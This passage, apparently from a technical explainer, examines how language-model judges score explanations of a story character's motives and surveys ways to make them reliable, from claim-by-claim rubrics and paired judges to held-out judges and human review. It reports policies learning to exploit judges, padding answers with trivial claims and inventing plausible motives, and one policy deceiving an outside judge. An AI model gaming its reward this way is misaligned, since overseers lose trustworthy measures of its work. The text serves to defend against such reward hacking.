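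The earlier Bayes' rule example gave answer A's explanation a likelihood of 0.5 and a prior of 0.60, for a product of 0.30. Answer C adds shame and fear. Ashamed people apologise more, so C's likelihood might be 0.60. But C claims everything A does and more, so its prior can't be higher than A's. If one in ten mothers who fit A's explanation also feel shame and fear, C's prior is 0.06 and its product is only 0.036.

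The calculation correctly favours A by a wide margin if the scorer treats the prior as a probability. In MindZero's household tests, the language model set the prior by judging whether a goal was plausible, and a story can seem more plausible as it gains detail. If the scorer gave C a prior of 0.55, C's product would be 0.33 and C would win. Inventing a feeling is the same trick as adding every item in the apartment to a goal, but an invented feeling is much harder to spot than an out-of-place item, such as an apple in the dishwasher.

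A language model that scores likelihoods is therefore still a kind of judge, but its task is narrower than deciding whether an explanation is good. Researchers can check some of its scores by counting how often people with a known goal take a given action, though they can't do this for most motives in a story.

Some mental states make no difference to behaviour. Leo's mother might feel ashamed and do what she would have done anyway. Her behaviour would then be equally likely with or without the shame, so the odds would never move from the prior, however long anyone watched her. Her own account could settle whether she felt ashamed, as the storytellers' accounts did in Wang, Dsouza and colleagues' test, but only if she remembers what she felt and is willing to say so.

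## Which changes to a judge make it more reliable?

A likelihood reward can't test a motive that doesn't affect behaviour, so some explanations will always need a judge. Developers can give the judge better information, a stricter rubric or further training, and they can monitor it while the policy learns. Few researchers have tested these changes on explanations of mental states, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

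### Adding a reference and cues

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of a judge on a task close to explaining intentions. People wearing camera glasses acted out short scripts, and models guessed what each wearer wanted a digital assistant to do. In one script, the wearer puts an object in a recycling bin and has a different item ready. The reference goal is to look up whether that second item can be recycled. The scripts also list cues to the goal, such as the wearer looking at an empty ingredient box.

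The judge, an open model with 70 billion parameters, received the predicted goal, the reference goal and the cues. It scored a very relevant goal 1, a borderline one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0. Human graders used the same scale after watching the video, but did not see the reference goal or the cues. The researchers then took pairs of goals predicted for the same video and counted how often two graders ranked them the same way, including ties.

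| Grader | What it used to assess the goal | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reference goal and script cues | 76.8% |
| Another person | The video | 75.2% |
| Program that picks the most similar of several listed goals | Reference goal and wrong options | 67.8% |
| Language model | A machine-written description of the video | 63.0% |
| Program that measures similarity of meaning | Reference goal | 59.5% |

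The judge with the reference and cues agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The judge with only a description did much worse, perhaps because a description can omit the detail that reveals the goal, as a summary of the toy-shop story would if it left out the noise. The similarity program did worst even though it had the reference, so a reference is not enough without a grader that can interpret it.

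These results don't show that the judge can identify the wearer's true goal. The human raters judged whether a goal seemed relevant to the scene, so a judge could match them perfectly and still accept a plausible goal that the wearer didn't have. The goals were also fairly obvious. When people chose from four options, they picked the scripted goal 93% of the time, even when the wrong options were similar to it. The cues were available only because the researchers had written the scripts. For an existing story, someone would have to select the cues, and a list that left out Leo's unheard shout could mislead the judge.

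### Marking each claim separately

A judge can't use a reference answer to rule out the shame and fear that answer C adds to a correct explanation. A stricter rubric would split an explanation into claims and require the judge to find a passage in the story that supports each one. Under this rubric, the judge would grade answers B and C as follows.

| Answer | Claim | Closest passage | Supported? |
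|---|---|---|---|
| B | She feels guilty about letting Leo down | She feels bad | Arguably |
| B | Leo is disappointed | None | No |
| B | She wants to teach him patience | None | No |
| C | She did not hear him ask for the robot | She does not hear him | Yes |
| C | She still thinks he wants the car | He told her he wanted it | Yes, if she remembers |
| C | The cars were sold out | The cashier tells her so | Yes |
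| C | She is ashamed of failing him in front of the cashier | She feels bad | No |
| C | She is afraid he will hold it against her | None | No |

The judge also needs to check whether the answer covers the reference's three points: the missed shout, the mother's belief and the lack of cars. An F1 score can combine the share of the answer's claims that are supported with the share of reference points it covers. Answer A gets 1. C gets 0.75, because three of its five claims are supported and it covers every point. B gets 0, because it covers none. D's remark about what the story leaves unstated isn't a claim about the mother, so D also gets 1 if the judge ignores that remark.

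In the earlier GRPO example, C scored the same as A, and training moved the policy away from D. With these new scores, A and D each get an advantage of +0.76, C gets +0.15 and B gets −1.68. C's advantage is positive only because B lowers the average. Without B, it would be −1.41. A good rubric can therefore reinforce an invented feeling when another answer in the group scores much lower.

A policy could also raise its score by adding trivial true claims to an answer that contains unsupported ones. If C added five supported claims, such as that Leo is in a toy shop, its supported share would rise from 60% to 80%. Developers could prevent this by counting only claims about mental states, or by capping the grade of any answer that contains an unsupported claim.

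A simple program can check that a quoted passage appears in the story, but the judge must still determine whether "she feels bad" is evidence of shame.

### Existing checks on beliefs and evidence

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) scores belief statements one at a time against reference beliefs, without requiring supporting passages. A model reads one of 895 short stories and lists what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. GPT-5 then matches this list with a reference list written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unmatched beliefs in either list lower the score.

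This method can reveal errors that don't show up in a single answer. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while he was away.

As a judge, GPT-5 agreed with people on 87.76% of matching decisions, with a kappa of 0.757. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced it with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed with people on 75.85%, the graded models' scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but their ranking barely changed. A lenient judge may therefore be good enough to compare models, but in training it would reward many statements that a better judge would reject.

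Claude's reference lists are also imperfect, with an F1 score of only about 73% on 21 stories for which people had written the reference beliefs. A model can therefore lose marks for a sound belief that Claude left out. A rubric based on passages could credit such a belief, but it would be harder to apply when the story only implies it. Bawatneh and colleagues asked ten models to label each belief as stated or implied, and the models' accuracy ranged from 54% to 89%. A judge looking for supporting passages would need to make similar distinctions.

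Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, include a check on evidence in the training reward. Their policy watches a video of several people, notes what it sees of their gaze and gestures, and answers a question. A fixed rule compares the people named in the notes with those involved in the event:

reward = precision × (1 + recall)

Precision is the share of named people who were involved, and recall is the share of involved people who were named. If two of the five people in a room were involved, naming only those two earns 2 points, naming one of them earns 1.5, and naming all five earns 0.8. This score has a weight of 0.2 in the full reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

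Kim and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Adding the score for naming the right people and a small reward for labelling the notes as gaze or gesture raised one model's accuracy from 41.1% to 50.4% and another's from 44.6% to 52.6%. On three other sets of social questions, the trained models scored less than two points higher than the original models.

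The rule checks only who took part, not what they did, when they did it or what it meant. A note that Leo's mother looks at him and plans to teach him patience would get full marks because it names the right two people. GRASP therefore rewards only a small part of grounding in observed cues. Kim and colleagues leave stricter checks on timing and a wider range of cues to future work.

### Keeping the lower of two grades

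A second judge can catch some of the first one's mistakes. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade each explanation and kept the lower grade, because they considered it worse to give an incorrect explanation too much credit than to give an incomplete one too little. The explanations concerned circuits, parts of a neural network that work together on a task, so the results may not carry over to explanations of intentions.

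Two people also graded a sample, and the researchers again kept the lower grade. The table gives kappa between the two people and between the lower model grade and the lower human grade.

| What they graded | Answers | Two people | Models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of one component's role | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Description of the circuit's overall task | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Whether a planned experiment would test a hypothesis | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

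Agreement was much lower on the third measure, but the two people didn't agree on it either. Changing the judge is unlikely to help much until people can apply the criterion consistently. This measure is the closest to deciding whether a passage supports a motive, since both depend on how evidence relates to a claim. Developers should therefore check that people agree on such decisions before asking a model to make them.

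Khan and colleagues did not test whether the lower of the two judges' grades matched people's judgments better than the average grade or a single judge's grade did. The second judge seems to have made little difference to the grades for component descriptions. GPT-5.4, generally the stricter judge, gave explanations by four models average grades of 0.48, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the lower grade reduced these averages to 0.46, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.25.

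Requiring two judges to both accept an explanation reduces wrongful acceptances only if the judges make different mistakes. If each accepts 20% of unfounded explanations and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. If they accept the same ones, the rate stays at 20%. The requirement can also increase wrongful rejections. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound explanations, again independently, together they will reject 19%. Answer D would lose marks if either judge penalised hedging.

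### Training the judge on expert ratings

A developer can also correct a judge's leniency by training it on human grades, as Wang, Dsouza and colleagues did with answers about true stories. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a similar experiment with critiques of arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to predict an expert's rating as a single digit from 0 to 9. The judge's rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each, which avoids the random variation from sampling a grade.

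Before training, the judge overrated poor critiques, especially those written by models. The table covers critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Author of the poor critique | Number | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 10% | 0% |

These figures are encouraging if the worry is fluent but unfounded explanations, but they come from one of five splits of the data, and the trained judge could have rated some of the 58 critiques 0.8. The model-written critiques were also unusually likely to fool a judge, because other judges had helped select them for the dataset. Across all five splits, training closed about half the gap in ranking errors between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

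The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge had not just memorised phrases. Results for Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained judge did worse than the original in two of the five divisions. Longer training on one division greatly improved the results in both languages.

A judge can pass the test with reworded critiques and still be wrong. Even before training, the judge gave the original and reworded versions almost the same ratings, although it was overrating many poor critiques. In the toy-shop example, a judge that accepted every rewording of the lesson in patience would also pass, despite being lenient.

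The researchers have not yet used this judge as a reward, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The judge gives its rating without reasoning first, because the experts supplied few written reasons for it to learn from. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them, so a policy might learn to exploit this one too, even though the judge agrees better with experts.

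### Choosing a grading scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that 12 graduate students and six models gave the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as summaries, moral choices and offensive language. Overall, the models' average grades agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The best scale varied between benchmarks, each of which supplied only 25 items.

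Li and colleagues suggest that a scale's range itself changes how graders use the numbers. Graders could give fractions on every scale, so the result doesn't compare coarse grades with fine ones. Li and colleagues did not test the 0–2 scale that psychologists use for Strange Stories.

The finding may matter less in training than in benchmarks. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which falls if one grader is consistently more generous. Suppose people give four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The coefficient is only about 0.77, but GRPO would calculate the same advantages from both sets of grades, because it subtracts the group's average.

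It matters more in training whether small differences in grades are meaningful, because standard GRPO can turn a one-point difference on a 0–100 scale into a large difference in advantage, as with Luo and colleagues' vocabulary reward. A coarser scale would remove such differences but also produce more ties, and a group in which every answer ties provides no training signal. Developers can grade the same answers several times to measure the judge's random variation, then choose a scale whose steps are larger than that variation.

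### Using a judge that never supplies the reward

Even a well-tested judge needs monitoring during training. One safeguard is a held-out judge, which grades copies of the policy but never contributes to the reward.

*From Cause to Effect* (Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev, 2026) uses a language model to check a model that explains films. The film model watches a clip and writes the chain of events that connects a given cause to a given effect. One score measures how closely its events match a reference. The other comes from a small language model that reads only the generated chain and answers multiple-choice questions about what happened between the cause and the effect. The paper uses both scores as rewards and as measures of success.

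| Content rewards used in training | Match with the reference | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 21.5% |
| Match only | 60.1 | 26.8% |
| Questions only | 57.0 | 37.8% |
| Both | 58.9 | 32.2% |

Each of the two scores rose most when it was the only content reward, so neither is an independent check on a policy trained to raise it. Ghermi and colleagues therefore added a held-out judge. Its scores rose after the model trained on reference chains, and again after reinforcement learning with both rewards. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the scores used in training, although the chains describe events rather than mental states.

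A held-out judge may share the training judge's weaknesses, because the two may have learned from similar text and may use the same rubric and the same faulty reference. One of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained also deceived GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training.

The earlier example shows how accurate the held-out judge has to be. In it, invented motives spread from 1% to 97% of explanations over 20 rounds, and 20% of the other explanations were sound. Suppose a held-out judge accepts the sound explanations and some explanations with invented motives, and rejects the rest.

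| Share of invented motives it accepts | Acceptance rate at the start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 39% |

Only the first judge's scores would reveal that invented motives are replacing sound explanations. The third judge accepts fewer invented motives than the training judge, which accepts 60%, but its overall acceptance rate still nearly doubles while sound explanations almost disappear. The held-out score falls only if the judge accepts invented motives less often than the explanations they replace. That is hardest to achieve on difficult stories, where few of the original explanations are sound.

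A held-out judge can also lose its independence if a developer repeatedly uses its scores to choose between training runs, because this tends to select policies that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Reading the highest-graded explanations

People should therefore also read some of the explanations, starting with those the training judge grades highest. Training reinforces these most, so a trick that fools the judge should appear among them early. If 10% of the top-graded explanations contain an unfounded motive, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one such explanation. If only 2% do, the chance is 64%, so developers need to repeat the check throughout training.

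The readers need the story but shouldn't see the judge's grade, which could influence them. They should also read a random sample of all explanations, because the top-graded ones can't show how common a problem is overall or whether the judge rejects sound answers such as D.

### An order of checks before and during training

The order matters because a mistake in the early steps can make the later results meaningless. For example, a faulty reference could make an accurate judge look unreliable.

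1. **Check the stories and references.** Have at least two people explain each story without seeing the reference. Correct or remove stories such as the one about Isabella's trip, where the accepted answer lacks support.
2. **Collect explanations from the policy itself.** Include fluent but unfounded ones, and have several people mark each claim against the story. If they can't agree, rewrite the rubric before testing any judge.
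3. **Compare judges on those explanations.** Try each judge with and without the reference, the cues and the claim-by-claim rubric. Measure how often it accepts unfounded explanations and how often it rejects sound ones.
4. **Change the text and the evidence separately.** Grades should stay the same when an answer is only padded or reworded, and should fall when the passage that supports it is removed. Add a length gate only if the judge rewards padding.
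5. **Correct the remaining errors.** Fine-tune the judge on some of the human marks and test it on stories it has not seen. Add a second judge only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses.
6. **Estimate what the policy could exploit.** Run an exposure audit of the corrected judge on the kinds of unfounded explanation found in step 2. A reasoning judge may be harder to exploit, but it needs the same audit.
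7. **Start with a short training run.** Decide in advance what will stop it, such as a falling held-out score or a rise in unfounded motives among the explanations that people read.
8. **Compare the trained policy with the original.** Use new stories, and have people mark both sets of explanations without knowing which policy wrote them.
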